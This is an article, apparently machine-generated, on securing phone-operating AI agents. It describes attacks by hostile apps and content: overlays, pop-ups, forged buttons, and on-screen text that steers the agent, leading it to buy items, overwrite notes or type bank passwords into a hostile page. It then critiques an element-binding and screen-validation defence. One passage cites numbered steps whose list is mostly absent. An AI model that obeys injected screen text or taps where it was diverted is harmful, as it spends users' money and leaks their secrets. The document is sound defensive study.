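# Checking a Mobile Agent's Taps Against the View Tree and the Current Screen

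## How a phone agent reads a screen and taps on it

A mobile agent is a program that operates a phone for its owner. The owner describes a task in ordinary language. A language model reads the screen and picks the next tap, swipe or text to enter, and the program carries out that action in the relevant app. Apps need no special preparation because the agent uses the same buttons and text fields as a person. But this also exposes the agent to attack. Android keeps apps apart from one another, but they share one screen, so a hostile app can cover, swap or imitate what the agent means to tap. One type of defence ties each action to an identified interface element and checks the screen again just before the action runs. These checks do not remove the risk from misleading on-screen text or from glitch tokens, which are units of text in a model's vocabulary that make the model behave erratically.

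Phone agents are already consumer products. Google's assistant Gemini opens an app on a virtual screen, taps through it and stops just before checkout so that the user can confirm. The feature started in March 2026 with six apps. By November, Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, had found 134 entries on Google's allowlist, some of them not yet working. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, the user first has to grant a permission that lets Gemini read and interact with other apps' screen content. Android Developers' *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes AppFunctions, named functions that an app can offer so that agents can call them instead of using the screen, but the agent still has to tap in apps that offer none.

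Phone makers build some agents into the system, as Honor does with its YOYO Assistant. Others, such as Zhipu AI's AutoGLM, run as ordinary apps. A third type, common in research, runs on a computer connected to the phone, as Alibaba's Mobile-Agent and Tencent's AppAgent do. In *From Assistants to Adversaries*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyzed nine agents across these three types and derived a common workflow.

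### The loop

One example task is to send John a WeChat message asking him to be on time for a 3 PM meeting. The agent breaks this into smaller steps: open WeChat, find John, open the chat, type the text, and send it. To open WeChat, some agents use an intent, Android's mechanism for starting another app. Others go to the home screen and tap the icon, as a person would.

Inside the app, every step follows the same loop. Suppose the agent has typed a message and only needs to tap Send. It captures the screen and passes the capture to the model, along with the task and a record of the earlier steps. The model returns an action, here a tap on Send, and the agent translates it into a command for the phone. The agent then captures the screen again and has the model check whether the message went out. If it didn't, the model may try a correction. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) assembled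 508 phone tasks for testing agents. The average task took about eight steps, on screens with about 37 interface elements each, and an agent could tap the wrong element at any step.

Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, write the loop down formally. Let S(t) be the state of the screen at time t. In round i the agent captures the screen at time T_o and later injects its action at time T_a:

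- O_i = Obs(S(T_o)), the observation
- A_i = Plan(O_i, M), the action the model derives from that observation and the agent's memory M

The action makes sense only if S(T_a) is the same as S(T_o). Qian and colleagues call this assumption "visual atomicity", and nothing in Android enforces it. The model usually takes several seconds to answer, while the phone keeps running. The time from T_o to T_a is the observation-to-action gap, and it causes trouble even without an attacker. In one of Qian and colleagues' illustrations, a phone call comes in while the agent is about to send a message, and the tap meant for the message answers the call.

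### What a screenshot contains, and what the view tree contains

A screenshot is a grid of pixels. To find the Send button in it, some agents run text recognition and an icon detector and match the results by position. More advanced agents give the whole image to a model that accepts pictures. *Controlling Android with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 150 lines of Python* shows that the second approach needs little code. The model receives the raw screenshot and returns a point on a scale from 0 to 999 in each direction, and a short script converts the point to pixels and sends the tap. This works on any screen the agent can capture, including web pages inside apps and games that draw their own graphics.

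A screenshot doesn't record which app drew each pixel, and a fully transparent window doesn't show up in it at all. A screenshot can also contain text that models read but people don't notice because it is too faint, as Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*.

The view tree is a structured list of the elements on the screen. Each entry, or node, describes one element. An invented node for the Send button might look like this:

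```
type:                 android.widget.Button
text:                 Send
resource identifier:  com.example.chat:id/send_button
owning app:           com.example.chat
bounds:               left 912, top 2088, right 1056, bottom 2208
```

The model can match the text against the task. The resource identifier is a name the developer gave the element, and it often stays the same when the button moves. It may not be readable. Wu and colleagues give the example of a name field in WeChat whose identifier ends in "odf". The package name is Android's identifier for the app that owns the element. The bounds are a rectangle in screen pixels, centred here at (984, 2148). Real nodes have many more fields, including whether the element is clickable and which window it belongs to.

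View trees can lack information the agent needs, however. Many Send buttons show only a paper aeroplane icon, and such a button has a name in the tree only if the developer wrote a content description for it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, measured how often developers do this. In AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of recorded phone tasks, 57% of the elements that needed a description had one. The figure was 27% for text fields, checkboxes and other inputs. In Rico, a collection from 2017, the overall figure was 18%. Web pages inside apps, and games that draw their own screens, often expose no nodes at all.

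Many agents therefore combine the two sources. A common technique is to draw numbered marks on the screenshot at the element positions given in the view tree, so that the model can answer with a number. Im and colleagues compared the options using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The agent completed 27% or 28% of tasks with only the tree, depending on the tree's format, under 5% with only the bare screenshot, and 33% with the numbered marks. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and the screenshot figure is probably a poor guide to current agents, some of which read raw pixels and never fetch the tree. Those agents have no node to tie a tap to, which matters for the defences.

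The name "view tree" doesn't distinguish between an app's view hierarchy and its accessibility tree. Android arranges the parts of an app's interface in the view hierarchy, which the app uses to draw itself and handle touches. The accessibility tree describes that interface to software outside the app, originally screen readers for blind people. According to Android Developers' official *AccessibilityNodeInfo* reference, the accessibility tree's nodes "may or may not map one-to-one to the view hierarchy", and a custom view can report itself as a whole tree of nodes. For example, a keyboard that the app draws as a single view can report a node for every key.

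Papers use the terms "view hierarchy," "UI hierarchy" and "accessibility tree" loosely. *Automotive-ENV* (2025), a benchmark for agents in car dashboards, calls the same listing a UI hierarchy in the text and an accessibility tree in the caption. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish between Rico's view hierarchies and AndroidControl's accessibility trees, which differ in content because only Rico's nodes include their full chain of parent classes. "View tree" can refer to whichever structured list the phone exposes to the agent.

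The distinction matters for security because apps supply much of the tree's content themselves, including node text such as "Send". *Not an A11y* (2026) therefore treats the accessibility tree as an untrusted channel. The tree can contain text from notifications, web pages, overlays (windows that one app draws on top of another) and hidden nodes that users never see.

### Delivering the tap

After the model chooses the Send button, the agent can press it in several ways, which differ in what the command targets.

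| Route | Typical user | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging bridge (`adb shell input tap 984 2148`) | Agents that run on a connected computer | A point on the screen |
| System input (`InputManager`) | Phone makers' built-in agents | A point on the screen |
| Gesture from an accessibility service (`dispatchGesture`) | Agents installed as apps | A point on the screen |
| Node action from an accessibility service (`performAction`) | Agents installed as apps | A node |

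The debugging bridge (ADB) is a developer tool that takes commands over a cable or Wi-Fi. Only software with deep access to the phone can use the system-input route. An accessibility service is an app that the user has allowed to inspect and operate other apps. Android Developers' *Create an accessibility service* documents two ways it can act. It can dispatch a gesture along a path of screen coordinates, or it can call `performAction` on a node to request a click without giving coordinates. The central system service passes that request to the element the node describes and, as aospbooks' *45 accessibility* explains, also enforces the security policy.

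The first three routes all produce a coordinate tap, which Android delivers to whatever is on top at that point when the tap occurs. Qian and colleagues stress that the agents do not verify which app receives the tap.

An agent that reads the view tree can still tap the wrong thing, because choosing a target from the tree and delivering the action to it are separate steps. In the workflow that Zhang and colleagues describe, the model sees numbered boxes and answers with something like "tap element 3". The agent then looks up where element 3 was and sends the phone touch coordinates, which don't identify the button. For example, Wu and colleagues list AppAgent as reading both the interface structure and the screenshot, and as delivering its actions through ADB. Transparent overlay attacks succeeded against it in every trial.

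Recovering the element from the point is also not trivial. AndroidControl records clicks as coordinates, not elements, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had to work out afterwards what people had touched. They took the deepest node whose rectangle contained the point. For 44% of the clicks, that node was not clickable and they had to move up to the nearest clickable element around it. For another 18%, neither the node nor any element around it was clickable. These problems arose even though nobody was attacking the phones. Element binding means that an action runs only if the chosen node is still the one that would receive it. To enforce this, an agent must either keep track of the node from choice to tap or solve this matching problem each time.

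### Where the attacker stands

The attacker in most of this work is an ordinary app on the same phone, which the owner installed for some harmless purpose. It has no root access and cannot alter the agent, the agent's model or the operating system, but it can draw things, open things and wait.

Researchers disagree about which permissions to assume such an app has. Wu and colleagues let it have the overlay permission, which allows an app to draw on top of other apps, arguing that users can be persuaded to grant it. Zhang and colleagues list what each attack requires, from no permissions to control of an accessibility service. *MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves overlays out of its benchmark because Android does not grant the permission by default. Comparisons of attack success rates across papers should account for these differences, since one team can consider an attack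 realistic for an ordinary app while another considers it privileged.

An app can be harmful even without the overlay permission. Qian and colleagues describe an attack that needs no dangerous permissions, because an Android app can bring another app to the front with an intent. However, they assume that the attacker wrote the app the agent is operating. In their example, the user asks the agent to write "Hello" in a notes app, and the agent decides to tap the button for a new note. While the model is still working, the notes app brings a shopping app to the front, with its Purchase button at the same spot, and the agent buys something.

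The developer of the operated app decides what the agent sees and when, whereas a bystander app would have to guess when the agent is at work and where it is about to tap. Jin and colleagues use a similar position to show a fake system dialog inside the hostile app's own window. The node that the agent taps belongs to the app it means to operate, so checking which app owns the node reveals nothing wrong.

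An attacker may not even have an app on the phone. *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025) studies attackers who only supply content, such as a seller who writes a product listing or a marketer who places an advertisement. A trusted app then displays that content to the agent.

### Six attacks and the assumptions they break

Wu and colleagues tested six attacks on the agent's view of the screen. Each makes an assumption behind the tap false: that the agent has correctly identified what is on the screen, that it is still there when the tap arrives, or that the agent has understood what it means.

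Four of the attacks concern what is there:

- A transparent overlay is an invisible window on top of a real control. The agent aims at the control and the overlay receives the tap.
- A forged element is a visible counterfeit, for instance a second Send button near the genuine one, which the agent picks because it looks right.
- A forged app icon belongs to a hostile app that copies the name and icon of a well-known one. It catches agents that open apps by tapping icons on the home screen.
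- View-tree interference uses an extra window to add nodes to the tree or mask the ones the agent needs, so that the agent's list no longer matches the app it is operating. Often the result is a stalled task and not a hijacked one.

Which of these attacks works depends heavily on where the agent gets its information. One commercial agent, which Wu and colleagues anonymised as Agent-D, has an image-based mode and a structure-based mode. Forged elements fooled it only in the image-based mode, and view-tree interference was much more effective in the structure-based mode.

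Pop-up interference breaks the second assumption. A window appears after the agent has chosen its target but before the tap lands, so the tap goes to the window. The shopping-app switch causes the same failure with a whole app instead of a pop-up. The transparent overlays that Wu and colleagues tested broke both assumptions, because they were placed just before the agent acted and so changed the screen too. An overlay in place from the start would work just as well on a coordinate tap, and a second screenshot would look exactly like the first.

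The remaining attack, display injection, uses on-screen text that the agent reads as an instruction or a reason to act differently. Wu and colleagues used phrases such as "cancel the task", and in one trial such text led an agent to overwrite the user's note. The button the agent then taps can be genuine, in the right app, and exactly where it was a moment before.

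## A test of the defence on one agent, before and after

In May 2025 Wu and colleagues tested element binding and screen validation on Alibaba's Mobile-Agent-v2, one of nine phone agents they had attacked. They added both checks, along with a stricter comparison of the user's instruction with the text on the screen, and attacked the agent again. Transparent overlays and pop-ups had each succeeded in all ten trials before the change, and succeeded in none after it. The experiment was small, though, and they describe the defence only briefly.

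### How AgentScan attacks an agent

Wu and colleagues built a semi-automated testing tool called AgentScan, which runs on a desktop computer connected to a phone through the debugging bridge. For each attack, it installs a purpose-built hostile app on the phone. The agent then gets an ordinary task, such as setting an alarm for 7 AM or clearing a shopping cart, and AgentScan records what happens. The team adapted the 44 tasks from a Google dataset to suit what each agent can do.

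AgentScan covers eleven attacks, including the six on the agent's view of the screen and two on the language model. In a malicious-instruction attack, someone types a harmful command, such as deleting every photo, and adds a pretext, such as a claim that the user has already agreed. In a glitch-token attack, an otherwise normal task contains an odd token.

The other three target the agent's use of Android. In package name forgery, a hostile app takes over the identifier of a genuine app, so an agent that launches the app by that identifier opens the hostile one. In deeplink forgery, a hostile app registers for the links that open a particular page inside another app. In log leakage, the agent writes private details to the system log, where other software may read them.

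Each language or interface attack was tried ten times on each agent, apparently once on each of ten different tasks. The Android-level attacks were scored only as yes or no.

The criterion for success varied by attack. For overlays, pop-ups, forged elements and forged icons, the hostile app led to a confirmation page, so an agent that reached it had clearly tapped the wrong thing. Display injection succeeded if the agent departed from its task and followed the misleading text. View-tree interference only had to make the agent miss a button or give up, and a glitch token could also succeed by making the agent fail its task. Phone agents fail many tasks even without an attack, and Wu and colleagues don't report how often these agents failed the same tasks when they weren't attacked, so some of the failures counted as successes for these last two attacks may have had other causes.

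### The nine agents without protection

Five of the agents were open frameworks: AutoDroid, DroidBot-GPT, AppAgent, Mobile-Agent and Mobile-Agent-v2. They all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so differences among them should come from their design, not the model. The other four were commercial products, which the paper calls Agent-A to Agent-D.

| Attack | Successes in each of the five open frameworks | Commercial agents affected |
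|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions | 5 to 9 of 10 | 0 of 4 |
| Glitch tokens | 1 to 4 of 10 | 0 of 4 |
| Forged elements | 4 to 9 of 10 | 1 of 4 |
| Forged app icons | 10 of 10 in three, not applicable to two | 0 of 4 |
| View-tree interference | 9 or 10 of 10 in three, none in two | 4 of 4 |
| Display injection | 2 to 10 of 10 | 1 of 4 |
| Transparent overlay | 10 of 10 | 2 of 4 |
| Pop-up interference | 10 of 10 | 2 of 4 |
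| Package name forgery | None in three, not applicable to two | 4 of 4 |
| Deeplink forgery | None in three, not applicable to two | 4 of 4 |
| Log leakage | None | 3 of 4 |

On average, 6.3 of the eleven attacks worked against each agent. Eight worked against AppAgent, the most for any agent, and in one test an attack got it to restore the phone to factory settings.

The transparent overlay and pop-up attacks each affected seven of the nine agents that Wu and colleagues tested. Agent-A and Agent-B withstood the overlay, and Agent-A and Agent-D withstood the pop-up. Wu and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their results in the introduction, where they call both attacks universally effective. Their looser claim in the conclusion, that all the agents are susceptible to manipulation of the interface, holds because every agent fell to at least one of the six interface attacks.

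The commercial agents were much harder to fool with words or pictures. Wu and colleagues suggest that these agents rely more on fixed rules and less on the model's reasoning. This probably also explains why view-tree interference affected all four, since a script that looks for a button with certain attributes fails when those attributes change. The commercial agents also launch apps through Android's own mechanisms, which exposed them to forged package names and links. One forged link allowed the hostile app to capture the start and destination of a trip. The package name test was more artificial, because the team had to replace the genuine app with the clone before the agent could open the clone.

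The 10/10 results for overlays and pop-ups are probably also due in part to timing. AgentScan timed both to the agent's next action, and the pop-up to within a few milliseconds of the tap. An ordinary hostile app would have to guess when to act, so these results are best read as what happens when the attacker's timing is right.

Wu and colleagues also used Mobile-Agent-v2, the agent they later repaired, to demonstrate how attacks combine. They assumed that the agent had the user's bank card password in its memory. The user asked it to transfer money. A transparent overlay diverted the agent's tap to a hostile page, and misleading text together with a malicious instruction then induced it to enter the password there. A single diverted tap can therefore do far more harm than one wrong action, because the agent keeps working on whatever page it has reached.

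### Three changes to Mobile-Agent-v2

In its original form, Mobile-Agent-v2 reads only the screenshot, using text recognition and icon recognition, so it has no node to tie a tap to. Wu and colleagues made three changes:

- They linked each action more closely to the corresponding view-tree and screen elements.
- They required a stricter match between the user's instruction and the text on the screen.
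- They added a validation of the screen before the action runs.

They describe each change in about a sentence. They don't say what counts as a match, what the validation compares, or what the agent does when a check fails. The agent could stop, look again or ask the user, and each choice would affect safety and convenience differently.

The table below shows their before-and-after counts, and its last two columns are calculated from those counts. The interval is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the protected result. The p-value, from Fisher's exact test, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the protection had no effect.

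| Attack | Unprotected | Protected | 95% interval when protected | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0–45% | 0.14 |
| Glitch tokens | 2/10 | 0/10 | 0–31% | 0.47 |
| Forged elements | 9/10 | 2/10 | 3–56% | 0.005 |
| Forged app icons | 10/10 | None | 0–31% | 0.00001 |
| Display injection | 10/10 | 2/10 | 3–56% | 0.0007 |
| Transparent overlay | 10/10 | None | 0–31% | 0.00001 |
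| Pop-up interference | 10/10 | None | 0–31% | 0.00001 |
| View-tree interference | None | None | | |
| Package name forgery | None | None | | |
| Deeplink forgery | None | None | | |
| Log leakage | None | None | | |

The last four rows are no evidence for the defence, because those attacks had already failed against the original agent.

### Which change did what

Wu and colleagues tested the three changes only together, so we can only infer which change stopped which attack. Some of the falls are easy to explain, but others are surprisingly hard.

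Screen validation is the obvious explanation for the fall under pop-up interference, because checking the screen again before the tap should reveal the new window.

Element binding probably made attacks with forged elements succeed less often. A counterfeit Send button looks right in a screenshot but belongs to a different app, so an agent that looks up the button's owner can tell it from the real one. Two attacks in ten still succeeded, and the paper doesn't explain how.

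The result for the transparent overlay is more puzzling, because the attack went from ten successes to none. Comparing two screenshots can't reveal a transparent overlay, and Wu and colleagues state that theirs left the view tree unchanged, so finding the Send button there a second time shouldn't help either. The protected agent may have stopped using coordinate taps and sent the click to the node itself, which an overlay can't intercept, or it may have queried Android for the windows over the target. The paper mentions neither. This result needs an explanation more than any other in the paper, since a developer who copied the defence from the description could easily build a version that misses the attack.

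Forged app icons raise a milder version of the same problem. An icon on the home screen belongs to the home-screen app, whichever app it opens, so checking the node's owner can't reveal a fake. The protected agent may have checked which app was in front after the tap. That would be a form of screen validation, but it would detect the fake only after the wrong app had opened.

Binding and a second look should do little against display injection, where the tapped button can be genuine. The fall from ten to two there most likely comes from the stricter match between instruction and screen text. That is also the only change obviously relevant to malicious instructions, but it's unclear how it would help, because "Delete all photos" matches a Delete button in the gallery app. The fall from two to zero for glitch tokens may be chance.

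The written discussion doesn't quite match the table. Wu and colleagues say that display injection, glitch tokens and "fake icon" attacks still succeed in some scenarios, but the table shows no successes against the protected agent for glitch tokens or forged app icons. The icon conflict may be only a matter of wording, because elsewhere the paper uses "fake icons" to mean counterfeit buttons such as Send, and forged elements did still succeed twice. Wording can't explain the conflict over glitch tokens, so either the team saw those attacks succeed outside the ten trials or the statement is a mistake.

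### The new dependence on the view tree

View-tree interference couldn't affect the original Mobile-Agent-v2, because the agent never read the tree. After the changes, the agent's actions depend on the tree, but the table still shows no successes for this attack. This is surprising, because the same attack succeeded in nine or ten trials out of ten against AutoDroid, DroidBot-GPT and AppAgent, which all rely heavily on the tree.

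The protected agent may choose its target from the screenshot and use the tree only for confirmation. If so, its response when the target is missing from the tree matters more than the zero attack successes in the table. If the agent stops, an attacker can stall it at will by disturbing the tree. Wu and colleagues count a task abandoned because of missing elements as a success for the attacker, so this design should have produced some successes. If the agent instead falls back on the screenshot, an attacker can disable the check by disturbing the tree and then placing an overlay. The reported result fits the fallback design better, unless the team carried over the earlier result without a new test.

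Reading the tree also gives attackers a second way to reach the model. *MobileInject* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that text written by an attacker, in a message or a web page for example, can appear in both the screenshot and the interface tree. It reports that attacks are more effective when they place the same instruction in both. An agent that treats a match between the two sources as a sign that the content is trustworthy would trust these injected instructions. We can't tell how much this affected the repaired Mobile-Agent-v2, because the paper doesn't say whether the model reads the tree's text or a separate program only looks up positions in it.

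### What ten trials can establish

Zero successful attacks in ten trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%, since an attack with that rate would still fail all ten trials about one time in forty. That upper limit is uncomfortably high for an agent with access to a bank account. To lower it to 1%, the team would have needed about 370 trials without a successful attack.

The before-and-after comparison is more reliable. Chance is very unlikely to explain the drops for overlays, pop-ups and forged app icons, and the drops for display injection (p of about 0.0007) and forged elements (0.005) are also convincing. The evidence is weaker for malicious instructions, where a fall from five successes to one would occur by chance about 14% of the time even with a useless defence. For glitch tokens the figure is 47%, so that result is almost no evidence that the defence works.

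Fisher's test treats the two sets of trials as independent. If the team ran the same ten tasks both times, a paired test would be more suitable, but it would lead to the same conclusions. For display injection, the paired p-value is about 0.008, because eight tasks changed, all in the same direction. For malicious instructions, it can't be below 0.125.

All of these calculations also assume that the ten tasks are a fair sample of what an agent does on a phone, which they aren't, because Wu and colleagues picked them from a list they had adapted themselves. Wu and colleagues also don't say whether they used the tasks while building the defence. If they did, the protected results would look better than they would on fresh tasks.

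### Missing measurements

Every hijacking attack would also fail against an agent that refused to tap anything, so we need to know how often the protected agent still completes ordinary tasks and how often it stops for no good reason. Wu and colleagues report neither, nor how much time the checks add to each step. False aborts could be common, because the content of a phone screen often changes by itself.

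Other teams have found ways to separate caution from incompetence. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Security of Mobile LLM Agents under Adversarial Prompts*, ran more than 2,000 attack trials on eight agents and paired them with runs of the same tasks without an attack. If an agent completes the clean task and resists the attack, it has shown some robustness. If it fails both, it may simply be unable to do the task. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *GhostEI-Bench*, put the same idea into a formula:

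vulnerability rate = (full successes + partial successes) / (all cases − benign failures)

A benign failure is a task that the agent fails through its own limitations, without being deceived. Excluding these failures can raise the attack success rate considerably. Display injection succeeded in two of ten trials against the protected Mobile-Agent-v2, a raw rate of 20%. If five of the other eight trials had been benign failures, the corrected rate would be two out of five, or 40%.

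Testing each change separately would have taken only 210 more trials. Seven attacks worked against the original agent, and each could have been run ten times on three versions with one change each. Without those tests, a developer can't tell whether screen validation alone would have been enough, or whether the instruction matching justifies its overhead. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026), which proposes a similar check for desktop agents, gives more detail. It describes three layers separately and sets a threshold for one of them from 50 trials without an attack and 30 with one. It also identifies an attack that this layer misses, an overlay far from the point of the click, so another team can at least predict where the check will fail.

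The test's biggest omission is probably an attacker who knows about the defence. AgentScan's attacks were designed for unprotected agents, and the paper reports no attempt to adapt them. For example, the pop-up appeared between the agent's decision and its tap, which is also when the new check runs. If the pop-up appeared before the check, it was easy to catch. An attacker who knew about the check would try to make the pop-up appear in the short time between the check and the tap. The paper doesn't report whether the test pop-ups appeared before or after the check.

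Jin and colleagues show why fixed attacks are a weak test even without a new defence. If the attack is on one particular page and the agent takes another route through the app, the test records the agent as safe although it never encountered the attack. Their tool tracks the agent's route, picks the point where an attack would matter most and rewrites the attack until it works or the budget runs out. On three types of agent, it outperformed attacks that people had written in advance. They didn't test it on the repaired Mobile-Agent-v2, and their attacks use misleading text and fake dialogs, not overlays. Even so, Wu and colleagues' protected figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

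Du and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues as an example of work that makes simplified or unrealistic assumptions about the attacker, such as fake apps already on the phone. The attackers in Du and colleagues' own work only need to place an advertisement or send a message. The criticism is fair for forged app icons, and even more so for forged package names. It has less force for overlays and pop-ups, because those tests are meant to show what happens once a hostile app is present. Even so, the defence works best against the attacks that demand the most from an attacker.

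### Repeats on newer models

The before-and-after comparison was published in 2025 and tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024. There appears to be no later version of the paper with more trials, and no public code for the protected agent. *DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, October 2026) still cites the May 2025 preprint.

Their own study comes closest to a retest, but only of the unprotected agent. They took screens from seven commercial shopping, food and travel apps and added text meant to steer the agent towards one item in a list. They counted a success only if the agent picked that item and had not picked it in a matching run on the clean screen. The most effective wording steered Mobile-Agent-v2 in 44.6% of cases with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL as the model, and in 42.8% with the newer Qwen3-VL.

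These rates are well below the 10/10 that Wu and colleagues found for display injection, but the two aren't comparable, because steering an agent to one chosen item is harder than getting it to depart from its task in some way. The model also makes a big difference. Hu and colleagues ran the later Mobile-Agent-v3 with several models in simulated apps, and the highest rate was 49.8% with Qwen3-VL, 23.4% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 19.5% with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A better model alone might therefore provide some of the improvement that Wu and colleagues got from their changes, at least for attacks that work by persuasion, but it doesn't stop an invisible window from catching the tap after the model has made its choice.

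Chen and colleagues built on Mobile-Agent-v2's architecture and tested it with a range of models. In 75 of their 110 cases, a deceptive overlay or a fake text message appears while the agent is working. Many models had a vulnerability rate between 40% and 55% across all 110 cases. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) covers three of the other frameworks from the AgentScan study, with newer models and a different attack.

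None of these teams tested the three changes. Hu and colleagues tried only general defences: a detector for injected text, slight distortion of the screenshot and a warning in the prompt. The 2025 trials, ten per attack, seem to provide the only before-and-after figures on the full set of AgentScan attacks for an agent that ties its taps to the view tree and looks at the screen again before acting.

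## Binding an action to an element of the view tree

The clearest evidence that element binding helps comes from web browsers, where pages also change while a model is working out its answer. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten browser agents on such pages. Layout changes always misdirected the seven agents that clicked on coordinates, but never the three that clicked on page elements.

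### What an action refers to

Jiang and colleagues write Bind(a, s) for the target of action a in state s, meaning the concrete element or value that the action refers to. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent captures it, and s_u the state when the action runs. The agent is vulnerable if

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

The first half of the condition is logically redundant, because the same action in the same state always has the same target. But it makes clear that a changed screen isn't dangerous in itself. Visual atomicity assumes that the whole screen stays the same, whereas this condition only concerns the target. If the clock at the top of the phone advances a minute, a tap on Send still has the same target.

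If the agent expresses its action as a coordinate tap, such as one at (984, 2148), Bind returns the topmost element at that point. If the agent expresses it as a click on a node, Bind returns that node, even if it has moved, or nothing if the node is gone.

Jiang and colleagues compare this to an old problem in operating systems. A program checks a file by name and then opens it by name, but between the two steps an attacker makes the name point to a different file. The usual fix is to get a handle to the file early and use it for everything else. Coordinates are like the file name, and a node is like the handle.

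Their condition misses an overlay that is already in place when the agent captures the screen, because a coordinate tap then refers to the overlay at both moments. Element binding therefore has to meet a stricter requirement. If n is the node the agent chose, then

Bind(a, s_u) = n

### A procedure for phones

Wu and colleagues don't spell out their procedure, so the one below is a reconstruction based on the definition and the functions that Android offers.

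When the model chooses a node, the agent stops if that node belongs to a different app from the one the task is about. Otherwise, it records the node's owning app, window, identifier, type, text and bounds. If other nodes share all of these except the bounds, the agent adds the text of the row or box around the chosen node to the record. If the record still fits more than one node, the agent stops.

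Just before the action runs, the agent reads the windows and nodes again instead of using a stored copy, and finds every node that fits the element's record, ignoring the bounds. It stops unless exactly one node matches and that node is enabled and visible. It then takes the centre of the node's current bounds and stops if a tap there would go to another window or to a node that isn't part of the matching one. Otherwise, it sends the click to the node itself, not to its coordinates, and stops if Android returns a failure.

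AFTER ANY STOP
9. Capture the screen again and let the model choose afresh.
   Never tap the old coordinates instead.
```

Step 1 is there because binding doesn't correct a wrong choice. If the model has picked a counterfeit Send button, the later steps will deliver the click to it. The ownership check catches only counterfeits that another app has drawn.

Step 5 ignores the bounds because a button that has moved is still the same button. Using them to choose between two matches would favour an attacker who places a copy where the original used to be. The bounds are still worth recording, for example so that the agent can look again when a button has moved far across the screen.

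Steps 7 and 8 overlap, because an overlay can't intercept a click sent to a node. Step 7 still keeps the agent from pressing a control that the user can't reach at that moment, such as one behind a system warning. It is also the only protection against overlays when the target accepts no click action and the agent has to fall back on a coordinate tap. This may be common, since many of the taps recorded in AndroidControl had no clickable node around them.

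### A Send button that moves, multiplies or disappears

In the invented chat app, the centre of the Send button was at (984, 2148) when the agent captured the screen. Four things might happen before the agent acts.

If the keyboard opens and pushes the Send button up by 900 pixels, a tap at the old coordinates would press a key. The record still matches exactly one node, so the agent clicks Send at its new position. A check that required an unchanged screen would wrongly abort the action.

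A second Send button may appear. If a hostile app drew it, its owning app doesn't match the record, and the agent clicks the original unless the copy covers it. If the chat app itself has opened a photo preview in the same window, with a Send button that has the same identifier, both nodes match and the agent stops. The stop may be unnecessary, but one button sends a message and the other sends a photo, so the agent can't safely guess between them.

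If a transparent overlay from another app covers the button, the node still passes steps 5 and 6 because it hasn't changed. In step 7, the agent finds the other app's window on top and stops.

Finally, a shopping app may come to the front and hide the button. No node on the screen then matches the record, so the agent stops instead of pressing the Purchase button that is now in the same spot.

### Ten browser agents

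Jiang and colleagues took ten open-source agents from GitHub, some made for browsers and others for operating a whole computer. They built nine web pages that change on a fixed schedule and added five cases on real websites. For each case, they set a rule for deciding whether the change had misled the agent. The attacker in their model runs the website and can change the page at will, but can't interfere with the agent or the browser.

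| What changes while the agent is deciding | Cases | Each of the three agents that act on elements | Each of the seven agents that click on coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up, a rotating advert, an advert that loads late; the carousels on eBay and Amazon | Failed 0 of 5 | Failed 5 of 5 |
| Data | A ticket price, a share price, remaining stock, an auction bid; live prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, a shared Google Sheet | Failed 7 of 7 | Failed 7 of 7 |
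| Expiry | A one-time password, a CAPTCHA with a time limit | Failed 2 of 2 | Failed 2 of 2 |

The three agents that resisted the layout changes were Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use. Jiang and colleagues explain that these agents click on an element rather than a point. The click reaches the element if it is still on the page. Otherwise, the click usually fails rather than landing on something else.

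The split is unlikely to be a coincidence. If resistance were unrelated to how an agent clicks, the three resistant agents would be exactly the three element-based ones only once in 120 times. However, these three also read the structure of the page, while six of the other seven see only screenshots, so reading the structure might have protected them. The evidence against this comes from only one agent, Midscene, which reads the structure, clicks on coordinates, and failed every layout case. Jiang and colleagues didn't run the same agent with both kinds of click, which would have been a cleaner test.

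The layout cases were also easy for element-based agents, because the changes covered the target or moved it. None of them gave the same element a new meaning, although a website's owner could do this. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that layout changes can also affect clicks on elements, for instance by changing identifiers. They don't report how many times they ran each agent on each case in this comparison, or how often the agents completed their tasks. An agent whose click failed would therefore count as having resisted.

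Element binding did not protect against changes in data. In one case, each agent had to buy a plane ticket if it cost $600 or less. The price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had looked, and all ten agents bought the ticket anyway. The Buy button remained the same element, so the three element-based agents clicked the button they had meant to click.

Some of the other failures are less worrying. One task was to report Apple's share price from a page that updates every few seconds. An agent that takes ten seconds to answer will often report an old price, but nobody has hijacked anything. An expired one-time password leads to a rejected login and another attempt, but it doesn't send a tap to the wrong place.

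An agent could guard against the ticket problem by also recording the price and requiring that it hasn't changed. For a simple limit, an ordinary program could read the price again and compare it with $600. But the agent must know which values its decision depended on. For "buy if the price is rising", it would need the price history as well. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem with a monitor that stops the action after any relevant change to the page.

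### From browsers to phones

Agents that read the view tree but act on coordinates still have the weakness of coordinate clicks. Qian and colleagues attacked six Android agents by bringing another app to the front, and captured single taps from all six with 100% success. Four of the six read the view tree, but three of those four (AppAgent, Droidrun and mobiagent) still act on coordinates. Every transparent overlay in Wu and colleagues' test had also worked against AppAgent.

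The fourth, mobile-use, lets the model click either a coordinate or a component. Qian and colleagues don't report which it used when the attack succeeded, so its failure is hard to interpret. If it used a component, something must have gone wrong in delivering the click, since the chosen component was no longer on the screen.

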